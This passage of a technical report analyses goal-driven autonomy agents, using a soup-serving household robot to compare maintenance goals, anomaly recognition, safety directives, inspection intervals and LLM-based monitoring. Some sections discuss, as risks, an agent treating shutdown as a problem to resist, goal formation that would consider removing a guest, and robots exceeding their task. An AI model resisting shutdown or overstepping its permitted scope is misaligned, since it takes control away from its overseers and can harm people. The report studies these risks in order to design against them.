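| Persistent goal: serve hot soup | when the robot believes it has served the soup | no | no | no | no |
| Maintain: no burner lit without food on it | never | yes | no | only because the burner is lit without food | no |
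| Maintain: no cloth near a lit burner | never | no | no | yes | no |
| Maintain: bowl on the table | when the guest has finished | no | yes | no | no |
| Rationale-based monitors | when planning ends | no | no | no | no |
| Explanation-based goal monitors | when the agent drops the goal | no | only after a discrepancy | only after a discrepancy | only after a discrepancy |

The three maintenance goals together give the right answer in every column, including D, where the robot should do nothing. They do so because the designer can choose which results to protect. Hot soup can remain an achievement goal, while the bowl's position becomes a maintenance goal for the length of the meal.

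The table is also a little unfair to the other mechanisms, because someone wrote the three conditions with these four situations in mind. Wording that looks sensible can still fail in other situations. For example, the robot would turn off the burner under a kettle if the guest went to answer the door, because a kettle isn't food.

### Does GDA need less foresight?

The robot can guard against an unattended burner only if someone has thought of that danger beforehand, and Aha argues that designers can't foresee every situation in a rich environment. A GDA agent checks for departures from what it expects, so it can respond to a change that no designer had marked as dangerous. For example, if the robot's model of the kitchen includes a dry floor, state expectations would reveal a leak from the sink that the three maintenance goals above would miss.

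At first, however, a wet floor is only a difference between two descriptions. To respond sensibly, the robot needs to know what causes leaks and that they are bad. The Minecraft agent had this knowledge from the start, because its designers gave it an expectation of good health and its model contained exactly two events that could reduce Steve's health. If Steve had stepped in lava, which also causes damage in the game, the agent could not have explained the damage correctly.

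I think the objection to GDA is right about judgement but only partly right about detection. GDA can detect changes that nobody anticipated, as long as its model has facts to describe them, but it still depends on someone's knowledge to decide which changes matter. A maintenance goal requires that knowledge earlier, because someone has to specify the harmful condition in advance, but they don't have to specify its cause. Specifying the condition takes little work for familiar hazards such as an unattended flame, and a maintenance goal is the only method discussed here that catches situation A.

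The two approaches can also be combined. Harland and colleagues' definition fixes the recovery goal R in advance, so a robot that maintains on-table(bowl) would respond the same way whenever the bowl left the table. If GDA's explanation step came between the violation and the choice of goal, the robot's goal would depend on why the bowl had left the table. The robot would mop up a spill but leave the bowl with a guest who had picked it up.

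## When an anomaly justifies a new goal

A robot that expects on-table(bowl) detects a discrepancy when a guest picks up the bowl to eat from it, although nothing has gone wrong. The robot has to determine whether the discrepancy is a problem before it forms a goal. Even if the discrepancy is a problem, the robot may not be entitled to deal with it.

### Loud music in a shared flat

Early GDA agents had no separate test for whether a discrepancy was a problem. ARTUE explained every discrepancy, even harmless ones, and used its goal-formulation rules to decide whether to respond. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2019) add such a test in *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*. Their example is a roommate who hears unexpected loud music. The music is a problem if she is preparing for an exam, but a benign anomaly she can ignore if she is doing her laundry.

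Write s_c for the current state, s_e for the state the agent expected, and G for its goal agenda, the set of goals it still has to achieve. A discrepancy d is a problem if:

- the agent observes d but did not expect it (s_c ⊨ d and s_e ⊭ d)
- d restricts some goal g in G, meaning that no plan can achieve g without eliminating d
- an explanation traces d to a root cause ω
- ω is not in G, so the agent did not intend it.

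"Restricts" has a strict meaning here. If the student could revise just as well in the library, the music would not count as a problem, because she could reach her goal without stopping it.

The explanation has to connect the anomaly to what the agent is doing. "Thoughtless neighbours cause loud music" is a problem explanation for the student but not for the roommate with the laundry. The program relies almost entirely on explanation to decide whether an anomaly is a problem. Experts write explanation patterns that each link a kind of anomaly to its causes and list conditions that the agent must observe. If a pattern matches, the agent treats the anomaly as a problem; otherwise, it treats the anomaly as benign and carries on with its plan.

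The definition calls for searching for a plan that would work despite the anomaly, but as Kondrakunta and colleagues describe it, the program only checks whether someone has written a suitable pattern. It therefore treats a danger that nobody thought of as benign by default.

### Mines inside and outside the shipping lane

Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. Ships enter along a fixed lane. The vehicle knows of two areas in the lane that probably contain mines, and its goals are to clear both and return home. It expects no mines elsewhere, so any other mine it meets is an anomaly. That mine endangers the ships only if it is in the lane.

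The experiment compared three agents. A plain planner cleared the two known areas and ignored every other mine. An eager agent cleared every mine it came across. The GDA agent cleared an unexpected mine only if it recognised the mine as a problem.

Six ships set out between 0 and 2 seconds of simulated time after the vehicle, and the score was the number that crossed safely. Kondrakunta and colleagues averaged ten runs for each scenario, with low, medium and high mine densities. When the ships left at once, few got through, whichever agent was in control. With a delay of half a second or a second, the GDA agent saved two more ships than the eager agent at medium and high density. At low density the two were almost level, since the eager agent had few irrelevant mines to waste time on. Delays beyond 1.5 seconds made no difference, because by then every agent had cleared all the mines it would.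 The plain planner was already heading home after one second, with mines still in the lane.

An earlier version of the experiment, from 2018, gave a point for each mine cleared from the lane. With a deadline of 35 seconds, the GDA agent scored 7, the plain planner 5 and the eager agent 2, so responding to every anomaly was worse than responding to none. With 80 seconds, the scores were 17, 10 and 11.

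In another test, the agent ran an institution and introduced 200 policies, some of which its employees opposed. Negotiating cost money, and ignoring a disagreement damaged the agent's reputation. The eager agent negotiated every time, while the GDA agent negotiated only if a disagreement had an intensity of 35 or more out of 100. The eager agent was slightly ahead between the 50th and 120th policies, but it ran out of money at about the 140th and its reputation began to fall. The GDA agent's money lasted longer.

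Both tests show that an agent benefits from ignoring harmless anomalies if it can identify them. They don't show that an agent can learn to identify them, because the designers supplied the criterion. In the simulated institution, for example, the formula for lost reputation becomes harsher at an intensity of exactly 35, which is also the agent's threshold.

The mine example also fits the definition poorly. A mine in the lane doesn't stop the vehicle from clearing either area or going home, because it can pass the mine as it does those outside the lane. The mine threatens the ships, and their safe passage is not one of the vehicle's goals. The program gets the right answer because whoever wrote the pattern knew what the lane was for. A household robot would face this difficulty all the time, because most of what can go wrong in a kitchen threatens the people there rather than the robot's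 goals.

### When the agenda is empty

Once the robot has served the soup, its agenda is empty, so an anomaly can't restrict any goal and therefore can't be a problem. This is correct for the cooling soup in situation D but not for the towel in situation C.

If the finished soup goals stay on the agenda, the definition classifies both anomalies wrongly. The cooled soup now counts as a problem, because no plan can make hot(soup) true while the soup stays cold. The towel still counts as benign, because it affects none of those goals. The next table applies the definition to a robot that expects the soup to be hot and the towel to be away from the burner.

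| Goals on the agenda | C: towel on burner | D: soup cools |
|---|---|---|
| none | benign | benign |
| the three soup goals, kept after completion | benign | problem |
| no cloth near a lit burner | problem | benign |

Only the maintenance goal gives the right answer in both columns, and only if the robot describes the discrepancy d correctly. If d is "towel on burner", the robot could satisfy the goal by turning off the burner and leaving the towel there, so d would not restrict the goal. If d is "towel on burner and burner lit", every plan that meets the goal eliminates d, so d counts as a problem.

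Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, defines a problem more broadly as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions. This definition doesn't require a current goal, and it includes significant risks to goals the agent might form later. In his example, a homeowner's neighbours leave their lawns uncut and abandon vehicles in the street. The value of the house falls, which is a problem even if the owner doesn't currently want to sell.

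By this definition, the towel is a problem for a robot with an empty agenda, because a fire would prevent it from cooking in that kitchen again. But almost any change limits some possible goal. Once the guest eats the soup, for example, the robot can't serve it to anyone else. The phrase "significant risk" has to exclude such cases, and Cox doesn't say how to measure significance. He also acknowledges that true problems are hard to separate from minor discrepancies.

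The definition is more worrying if it refers to the robot's own choices. A person who switches the robot off for the night limits its actions at least as much as a broken wheel would. If the robot treated every such limit as a problem to solve, it would have a reason to resist being switched off. A household robot would be safer if its definition referred to harm to people and their property.

### The case against self-set goals

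Even an agent with a good definition can misread the scene, since what looks like a cloth on the burner may be a heatproof mat. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes an assistant that uses a wearable camera to guide people through long tasks. When one participant reached for cinnamon, the system mistook the movement for a reach toward the banana slices next to it, and corrected itself once the participant had picked up the cinnamon. An assistant that only gives advice can recover easily from such an error, but a robot that had already taken away the bananas would have more to correct.

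The agent may also undo something that a person did on purpose. A bowl of soup on the floor may have fallen, or someone may have put it there for the cat. Kondrakunta and colleagues' definition of a problem excludes causes that the agent intended but not causes that someone else intended, so a guest's deliberate act counts as a problem if it blocks one of the robot's goals.

Their method of forming goals adds to the danger. The agent works back through the explanation and considers removing the actors and objects that caused the anomaly. In the harbour, this produces sensible goals, such as clearing the mine or apprehending the enemy ship that laid it. In the kitchen, if the explanation were that a guest laid a towel on a lit burner, the agent would consider removing the guest as well as the towel and the burner.

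Finally, the robot may exceed its task. Someone who asks for soup gives the robot permission to use the stove, but probably not to reorganise the cupboards so that towels are harder to reach. Cox says the question of how to limit an agent's independence is equally important, but leaves it for other work.

### Limiting what the robot may do

Goal-reasoning research on limits has mainly been about refusal. Coman and Aha (2018), in *AI Rebel Agents*, present a framework for agents that don't do what people want. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, ask when an assistive robot should only react, when it should take the initiative and when it should override a command. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) considers disobedience at different levels of autonomy and proposes initial boundaries.

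*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes the most concrete mechanism. Its agents have built-in directives, such as "avoid any red zone", which take priority over the user's task. Each directive is a function that returns "true" for a state that needs the agent's attention. Before every action, the agent checks its directives against the current state and then against the state it predicts the action will produce. If it finds a violation, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command, while the other changes its task list and continues.

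For example, a simulated aircraft is about to move down the map into a red zone. The adaptive agent considers the moves that avoid the zone (up, left and right) and chooses left because that move ends closest to the destination. In two simulated domains, agents with directives never violated them, and they still pursued the user's goals where feasible.

However, these directives would not make a robot vigilant after its task. The algorithm checks them only when it is about to take an action, and it returns immediately if the task list is empty. If a red zone formed around an aircraft that had already arrived, the algorithm would not check them. The experiment could not reveal this gap because new red zones never appear where an agent is.

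Setting a goal also differs from refusing a command because it leads the robot to change the world rather than leave it as it is. A designer could limit self-set goals by giving the robot a short list of those it may adopt without a request, such as turning off a heat source or calling a person. Aha's objection to lists, that designers can't foresee every situation, has less force here because the list covers responses rather than dangers. Calling a person is a reasonable response to an overflowing sink even if no designer thought of sinks. The drawback is that the robot will not mop the floor unless someone asks.

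### Alerting and asking

A robot that only alerts people can't do much physical damage, but it can annoy them. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an assistant for players of a game, four of ten participants objected to its unrequested interventions, mainly because it commented after each move, even when a player was still in the middle of a change. They rarely objected to the content, and some of them liked its explanations when they had asked for them.

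An assistant that stays quiet most of the time fares better. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) tested a tutor that could see learners' written work. It stayed silent after 96% of its analyses and sent no unrequested messages to eight of the 40 participants. The others received about four each and rated them as supportive and not interrupting. Of the 12 participants who wanted more, 11 had already received some. The small number of messages may be enough to explain the favorable response. It may also have helped that the tutor reacted to evidence of an error rather than to a pause in the learner's writing.

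*ProAgent* (2025) supports the second reason. After a study with 20 participants, it recommends that an assistant should not offer help just because a relevant object is present. For example, a towel on a lit burner would justify an alert, but the mere presence of a towel in the kitchen would not.

Timing matters as well. In a study of 30 people, *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) found that only 26.7% would accept correct help that competed with what they were doing. The figure rose to 97.8% for work the agent did while they slept, even if they had to revise the result in the morning. When content quality was equal, participants chose the agent that kept to their preferred depth of intervention in 88.3% of comparisons. A robot could reasonably wait until the guest has finished eating to deal with a scorched pan, but it has to remove a towel from a flame right away.

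Asking first is the obvious safeguard against misreading a scene or undoing something deliberate, but it has drawbacks even when there is no hurry. Participants in the *ProAgent* study found some rival systems less useful because they often asked whether the user needed help and didn't provide it. In an emergency the drawbacks are much more serious, since a guest who has gone to answer the door may not reply before the towel catches fire.

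All of these systems gave information or did work on a computer. People can ignore an unwanted message, but not a robot arm reaching across the table for their bowl. The studies are therefore better evidence about when a system should speak than about when a robot should physically act.

### Harm and reversibility

Whether the robot should act, ask or do nothing can depend on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the anomaly is a real problem, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. If the robot can't ask, acting is better than doing nothing when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when:

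p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a kitchen fire is 1,000 times as bad as relighting a burner. The robot should then turn off the burner under what looks like a towel even if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the object is a towel. If taking soup away from someone who is eating it is four times as bad as letting the soup get cold, the robot should reheat the soup only if it is more than 80% sure that the person wants this.

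The calculation applies to goals and not just to anomalies, because one anomaly can justify several goals with different risks:

| Possible goal | If the robot does nothing | What could go wrong if it acts | Reasonable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn off the burner | wasted gas and a growing fire risk | someone has to relight it | act, then tell the guest |
| C: turn off the burner | the towel may catch fire within moments | someone has to relight it | act at once, then tell the guest |
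| C: pull the towel away | the towel may catch fire within moments | the robot carries burning cloth across the room | only if the towel is not alight |
| B: mop the floor | someone may slip | the robot throws away the cat's dinner | ask |
| D: reheat the soup | the soup becomes comfortable to eat | the robot takes the bowl from the guest | leave it alone |

To fill in such a table, the robot has to predict what will happen if it does nothing. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a system for assistants in shops that does this. The system chooses among five interventions, including holding back, and makes a forecast for each.

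Considering reversibility also reduces the risk that a robot will relight a burner because its expectations include the flame. Turning a burner off is usually easy to reverse, but lighting one by mistake may start a fire. A designer could therefore let the robot turn burners off on its own initiative but never light them. If someone then relights a burner that the robot turned off, the robot should lower its estimate of p instead of turning the burner off again.

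The rule can fail if its estimates are wrong. For example, an agent might estimate that turning off a burner is easy to reverse, but it may not be if a cook is making caramel. Kondrakunta and colleagues suggest adding an importance factor to their definition so that an agent can rank its problems, but they leave this for future work.

### Checking the agent's own reasoning

An agent can also form a bad goal because a step in its reasoning failed. MIDCA's second loop looks for such failures using metacognitive expectations, which concern the agent's own reasoning instead of the outside world. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, describe the complete process. Each expectation has three parts:

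(mental state before, mental action, mental state after)

A mental state records the current goal, the goal agenda, the plan, the model of the world, any discrepancies, any explanations and the last action. Mental actions include planning and explaining. If the agent has a goal before it plans, it should have a plan afterwards, and if it has a discrepancy before it explains, it should have an explanation afterwards.

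One example is a gardening agent that has to kill invasive plants and preserve native ones. It doesn't know that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares. It sprays an invasive plant, a native plant next to it dies, and the agent can't explain why. The missing explanation violates a metacognitive expectation. The second loop retrieves a stored pattern, which attributes the failure to incomplete knowledge, and sets the goal of learning more about spraying. A learning algorithm works out the effect on neighbouring squares from examples, and the agent adds it to its model. The agent can then reject a goal that would require it to kill a native plant.

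In 2,000 random trials with one to 20 goals each, the learning agent achieved more of its goals than a standard planner. The advantage was smaller in a second set of trials with a smaller share of native plants, where spraying did less accidental damage. The standard planner could neither learn nor reason about its goals, so the trials don't show how much of the advantage came from metacognition. An agent that learned from every dead plant without monitoring its own reasoning might have done just as well.

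These checks can detect when a step produces no result, but not when its result is wrong. Cox and colleagues note that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying nearby, it would have had an explanation and the expectation would have held. The agent would then have set out to stop the other gardener, which would have been useless and unfair if the agent's own herbicide had killed the plant.

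The formal definition by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues is weaker still, because the expectation holds if the agent has at least one discrepancy before the step and at least one explanation after it. If the bowl fell and a towel landed on the burner at the same moment, explaining only the bowl would pass the check. Situation A would not trigger the check, because the lit burner is not a discrepancy.

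The expectation also conflicts with Kondrakunta and colleagues' test for problems, although both come largely from the same research group. The mine-clearing program treats an anomaly without an explanation as benign, whereas the gardening program treats it as a sign that the agent's knowledge is faulty. An agent that used both rules unchanged would start diagnosing itself whenever it met a harmless mine. It would need an explicit way to record that it had considered an anomaly and found it unimportant. According to Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, how to determine that a discrepancy requires no new goal is an open problem.

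Metacognition also takes time. Cox and colleagues warn that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to spend its resources on solving the problem or acting. If a towel is on a flame, the robot should turn off the burner before examining its reasoning.

None of these expectations concerns the agent's authority. *Self Monitoring, Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (Dannenhauer, 2016) had the wider aim of building agents that detect when their behaviour has exceeded their boundaries. A designer could work towards this by adding another metacognitive expectation that if the robot adopts a goal nobody requested, its memory should contain either permission or evidence of an emergency. But MIDCA's seven-item mental state doesn't record who requested a goal, so the designer would have to add that information first.

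## How often to check and when to stop watching

A robot with the right maintenance goals and permission to pursue them still has to look at the stove before it can act. Each look uses battery power, computation and time. Earlier GDA research treated observation as if it used no resources. Dannenhauer and colleagues took these resources into account and asked how an agent can reach its goals while using as few as possible on observation.

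### The guiding sensing problem

They call this the guiding sensing problem, and first set it out in *Informed Expectations to Guide GDA Agents in Partially Observable Environments* (2016). In the 2020 version, the input is (Σ, s₀, G, c), where Σ is the model of the environment, s₀ is what the agent knows at the start, G is the set of goals it might pursue, and c gives the cost of each sensing action. A solution is a sequence of ordinary and sensing actions in which:

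- the preconditions of every ordinary action hold in the world when the agent takes it
- the agent senses each effect of an ordinary action before it takes the next one
- the goal the agent is pursuing at the end holds
- the total cost of sensing is as low as possible.

A solution can stop as soon as the goal holds. Later checks satisfy no further condition, so an optimal agent skips any that use resources. By this definition, a robot that kept monitoring the stove after serving the soup would be using its sensors unnecessarily.

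Dannenhauer and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. Nobody knows a method that solves PSPACE-hard problems quickly in all cases.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, which is deciding whether a classical planning problem has a plan of at most k actions. It gives each action one extra effect, then counts one unit for sensing that effect and zero for sensing anything else. The agent has to sense every effect, so its total equals the number of actions it takes. Deciding whether the total can stay within k therefore also decides whether a plan of at most k actions exists.

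Every check in this construction confirms what the agent predicted. The difficulty comes from finding a short plan, not from deciding when to check. Once the soup is on the table, the agent has no plan left to find, so the result doesn't rule out a simple way to time checks on a stove.

Deciding when to look can also be computationally hard. Kapoor and Nair (2025), in *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost*, study an agent that can either accept a penalty at each step to see the next state or act blind. When it acts blind, the agent knows only the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. That list of actions can grow without limit, which makes finding the exact optimum intractable in general. A good policy stays blind until the expected loss from acting on stale information exceeds the penalty for looking. If the penalty is small enough, the best policy is to look every time. Hansen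 (1994), in *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution*, had already argued that the best rate probably lies between sensing after every action and never sensing, and that it should vary with the state.

### Checking every five actions

Dannenhauer and colleagues tested several checking rates in two simulated worlds. Marsworld is the world described earlier, where any beacon or flare may later go out. The agent sees its own square and the four next to it without using any units of sensing, and each check on anything farther away uses one unit. In Blockscraft, the agent builds a ten-block tower while unseen agents remove blocks. It looks down from above, so checking the top two blocks of each tower uses no units, and checking each lower block uses one.

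The first experiment used 1,000 random scenarios in each world and left out the final goal check. Agents that checked only the preconditions of their next action usually stopped because they wrongly believed they had met their goals, as did the agents with immediate expectations. Agents that checked informed expectations after every action achieved all their goals. Agents that checked everything they believed about the world did too, but their checks used far more resources.

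The second experiment restored the goal check and made the worlds less stable. In Marsworld, for instance, the chance of a failure per action rose from 20% to 35%. All the agents now succeeded, so they differed only in sensing cost. The table gives the average over 1,000 scenarios, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| When the agent checked informed expectations | Marsworld | Blockscraft |
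|---|---|---|
| after every action | 9.63 | 20.38 |
| every 2 actions | 5.12 | 11.50 |
| every 5 actions | 3.22 | 4.64 |
| every 10 actions | 4.39 | 6.13 |
| every 20 actions | 7.34 | 8.11 |
| only when it believed it had succeeded | 15.06 | 13.31 |

An agent that checks after every action spends resources on many checks that find nothing. An agent that rarely checks works until it believes it has finished, spends resources verifying the goal, finds that something has failed, and goes back to work. It may repeat this several times. Its resource use also varies more. In Blockscraft, the standard deviation of resource use was 9.82 percentage points for agents that checked only when they believed they had succeeded and 2.59 for those that checked every five actions.

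Dannenhauer and colleagues expect worlds that change faster to need more frequent checks, but they left this for future work. They also suggest that an agent could learn to sense each fact with a probability that depends on how long ago it last checked it.

### After the last action

If the soup robot checks after every five actions, it stops checking once it has put the bowl on the table, because it takes no more actions. This would do no harm in the two simulated worlds, where outside events occur with a certain probability per action, so nothing changes while the agent is idle. In a kitchen, a guest can drop a towel on the burner while the robot is motionless. The robot therefore has to time its checks by a clock or respond to events.

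*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compared these two options on 100 tasks in simulated web applications, such as watching a share price and telling the user when it reaches a target. In the clock version, the agent could sleep for as long as it chose before checking again. In the event version, a small program compared the page's text with an earlier copy every second and called the language model only if new text had appeared. The paper notes that many agent workflows assume, as classical planning does, that the world changes only through the agent's own actions.

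When tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% of them with the clock, at a median cost of $4.65, and 69% with events, at $0.48. It reacted faster to the event it was waiting for with the clock, taking a median of 39 seconds against 55. In the shorter, ten-minute tasks, agents using the clock often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, which raised the cost. *Learning to Wait* (She, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that frequent polling also dilutes a model's context with redundant observations.

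The event version technically polls too, but its frequent check uses few resources, and it only rarely runs the more demanding one. A household robot could do the same by running a heat or motion sensor all the time and turning on the camera and vision model when a reading changes.

This arrangement would catch the towel in situation C but could miss the burner in situation A. The burner was already lit when the watch began, so it is part of the baseline the robot uses to detect changes. The robot needs to inspect the whole kitchen once when its plan ends before it can safely wait for changes. It also needs an occasional timed check in case the sensor misses something.

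### A check every ten minutes

Maintenance engineers also have to decide how far apart to space timed checks on equipment whose faults stay hidden until someone tests it, such as a hospital's standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, sets out the usual way to choose the interval. The kitchen example below is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

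Suppose that one check costs c, new hazards arise at an average rate of λ per minute, and each undetected hazard does harm h per minute. If the robot checks every T minutes, it spends c/T per minute on checks. A hazard is equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts T/2 minutes before the robot finds it. The total cost per minute is:

C(T) = c/T + λhT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

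T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1 unit, hazards arise once every 100 minutes on average (λ = 0.01), and each hazard does 2 units of harm per minute. The best interval is then √(2/0.02) = 10 minutes. At that interval, checks account for 0.1 units per minute and expected harm for another 0.1. The interval doesn't have to be exact, since checking every 5 or every 20 minutes raises the total only from 0.2 to 0.25. Because of the square root, the robot should check only twice as often for a hazard that does four times as much harm per minute.

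λ is unknown in a new kitchen, but a robot could start with an educated guess about how often to check. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* describes a monitoring agent that bases this guess on the task, using different intervals for email and quarterly earnings, and then adjusts the interval as it goes.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Hazards arise at a constant rate.
- Every check finds every hazard present.
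- Checking and repairing take no time.
- Harm builds up steadily and stops when the robot finds the hazard.
- The interval is short compared with the average time between hazards.

The last assumption is safe in this example, where the interval is 10 minutes and the time between hazards is 100 minutes. It fails when checks are very expensive. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) discusses a machine that breaks down once every 100 days on average and costs 90 days' profit to inspect. The best interval is about 467 days, but the square-root approximation gives about 138.

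The assumption about detection is much less safe. In *HomeSafeBench*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models explore simulated homes and report hazards. The best model scored about 34.7% on F1, a measure that combines the share of hazards found with the share of reports that are correct. A human inspector scored 98.0%. If each of the robot's checks had only an even chance of finding a hazard, the average delay would triple, from T/2 to 3T/2, and the best interval would drop from 10 minutes to just under 6. Even this assumes that the checks are independent. If a pot hides the towel from the camera, more looks from the same spot won't help. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves the general problem for tests that take time and can fail.

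A check is also worth making only if the result could change what the robot does. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* accounts for this by valuing a report partly by how likely it is to change the plan. So the robot has no reason to measure the soup's temperature in situation D, because it would leave the bowl alone whatever the reading.

A robot may have to divide its checks among several hazards. In *When Should Agents Check External State?*, Di, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed number of checks to use over a simulated week on conditions they had to act on. With only 10 or 21 checks, a policy trained to save some for later beat all four hand-designed schedules. A fixed-interval schedule needed 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks to match it. With 31 or 42 checks, saving them brought no benefit, and the agent did just as well by considering only whether a check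 was useful now. A robot with a full battery and one stove to watch probably has enough checks that it doesn't need to save any. If it had only 10% of its charge left and also had to watch a running bath and a sleeping child, it would benefit from saving some for later.

### Harm that can't wait

A towel on a flame doesn't do a little harm each minute. Suppose that it causes a fire two minutes after it lands, that the fire does 1,000 units of harm, and that nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. A robot that checks every 10 minutes arrives in time only if its next check happens to fall within those two minutes, which is a 20% chance. For any interval longer than two minutes, with D as the harm from the fire, the cost per minute is:

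C(T) = c/T + λD(1 − 2/T)

The next table compares this with the slow hazard, keeping c = 1 and λ = 0.01.

| Minutes between checks | Cost per minute, slow hazard | Cost per minute, fire after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 6.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 8.10 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 9.05 |

The ten-minute interval, which was best for the slow hazard, now leads to about 16 times the loss of checking every two minutes. An intermediate interval is no longer the best choice. The robot should check every two minutes if 2λD is greater than c. If 2λD is smaller, checking adds more loss than it prevents, so the robot should not check for this hazard at all.

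Two minutes is still too long, because the robot has to recognise the towel and reach the stove. If that takes a minute, it has to check every minute. Some hazards develop even faster. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models detect unsafe actions in the home, found that low sampling rates missed short-lived hazards and that five frames per second worked best. At that rate the robot is watching continuously, and turning off the burner would deal with the towel with much less effort.

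Fast harm is easier to handle when the robot can predict its timing. Atkin and Cohen (1993), in *Genetic Programming to Learn Monitoring Strategy*, describe a robot that has to get as close as possible to an obstacle without touching it. One strategy is to move a fixed fraction of the remaining distance before each look, so the robot looks more often as it gets closer. Similarly, if a pan is expected to boil dry in 40 minutes, a robot that always waits half the remaining time would check it after 20, 30 and 35 minutes. No similar strategy works for the towel, because the robot can't know when a guest will put one down.

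### When the watch can end

The standard inspection model assumes that inspections continue forever, but a robot has to stop at some point. A quiet half hour isn't a good enough reason to stop, because if hazards arise at a constant rate, the next ten minutes are as dangerous as the first ten were. Agents do stop for this reason, though. In 20 of the SentinelBench tasks, as on most evenings in a kitchen, the awaited event never happens, and the agent succeeds only by watching until the end. In the ten-minute version, GPT-5.4 did this 95% of the time when it waited for events but 70% of the time when it used the clock. According to its logs, it sometimes gave up even after noting that the condition had not been met.

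The best reason to stop is that the source of the hazard is safe. In the example above, an hour of watching carries an expected loss of 12 units, half from checks and half from harm, so a single trip to turn off the burner is usually worth it unless another pot needs the flame. The robot should confirm the result by looking at the burner rather than relying on its record of turning the knob. An electric hob also stays hot for a while after being switched off, but the robot can check it less often as the danger fades. *Inspection Policies* gives a version of the formula for a changing hazard rate, in which the number of checks per minute is √(λ(t)h/(2c)). If λ falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, the interval grows from 10 minutes to 20. The robot can reasonably stop when the remaining expected harm is less than the loss from one more check.

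The robot can also stop watching the stove if a fixed device takes over. A smoke alarm or an automatic shut-off valve works continuously, so it suits fast hazards better than a robot that comes by every few minutes. But it covers only the hazards it can detect. A smoke alarm won't respond to the bowl on the floor, and it won't respond to the towel until there is smoke. Even then, somebody still has to come. The alarm may also have failed without anyone noticing. *Inspection Policies* includes one policy for standby equipment that chooses the longest test interval that keeps the probability of a hidden failure when the equipment is needed below a set limit. If an alarm fails once in ten years on average and the household tests and repairs it every month, it is out of order about 0.4% of the time.

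A person can also take responsibility for the stove, but only by agreeing to it. The robot can't hand over responsibility by announcing "the burner is still on" to an empty room, or assume that a guest who asked for soup has agreed to watch the stove. It should tell the guest about the hazard and wait for an answer. If the guest agrees and then leaves the kitchen, the agreement has probably lapsed, so the robot still has to keep track of where the guest is.

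Sometimes the robot has to leave for another task. This is the weakest of the four reasons to stop watching, because the stove is still as dangerous. If the robot is away for L minutes and nobody else is watching, the expected harm from slow hazards is λhL²/2. With the earlier numbers, that is 1 unit for a 10-minute absence and 9 units for 30 minutes, so several short absences are better than one long one. Before leaving, the robot should turn off the burner or find someone to watch it. If a person has fallen in the hall, the robot should go at once, turning off the burner only if the knob is within reach. This interrupts the watch but doesn't end it. When the robot returns, it should inspect the whole kitchen again, because its earlier picture of the room is out of date.

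## Language models as planner, monitor and goal-setter

To inspect a kitchen, a robot has to know which things it sees are dangerous. In earlier GDA agents, people supplied such knowledge by hand. For example, experts wrote ARTUE's principles and the explanation patterns for the mine-clearing vehicle. A language model has already learned from text that an unattended burner can start a fire, so it could write the expectations, suggest explanations and propose goals. However, it rarely proposes goals without a prompt. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, conclude from a survey that current agents still depend on outside instructions.

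A robot can use this knowledge only if it keeps observing, so it matters a great deal what triggers each system's checks and whether they continue after the goal is met.

### A GDA loop for language-model agents

Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, propose GDA directly for agents built on language models. Their design takes over the two memories of the 2010 video-game agent, one for expectations and one for choosing new goals. Each stored expectation now comes with a plan and describes the state once the goal is achieved. The loop runs as follows:

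1. The agent starts to pursue an initial goal.
2. For as long as the environment is active, the agent reads the current state and its current goal.
3. While it is pursuing that goal, it waits for a time t, retrieves the expected state from memory and observes the actual state.
4. If the two differ, it looks up the mismatch, retrieves a goal and starts to pursue it.

A timer triggers the checks, so they don't depend on the agent's actions. But as written, the agent makes the comparison in step 3 only while it is pursuing a goal. Once the soup is on the table and the agent is idle, the outer loop keeps reading the state of the kitchen but doesn't compare it with anything.

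Moving the comparison into the outer loop would fix this if the memory also held an expectation for an agent with no goal. A designer could store a case in which nobody is cooking and all the burners are off. That expectation would not come from the soup plan, so it would reveal the lit burner in situation A, which all five kinds of plan-based expectation miss.

The proposed learning rule could work against this. When a plan serves its goal well enough, the agent stores the resulting state as what to expect next time. If "well enough" means only that the guest got hot soup, an agent that left the burner on will learn to expect a lit burner at the end of the meal.

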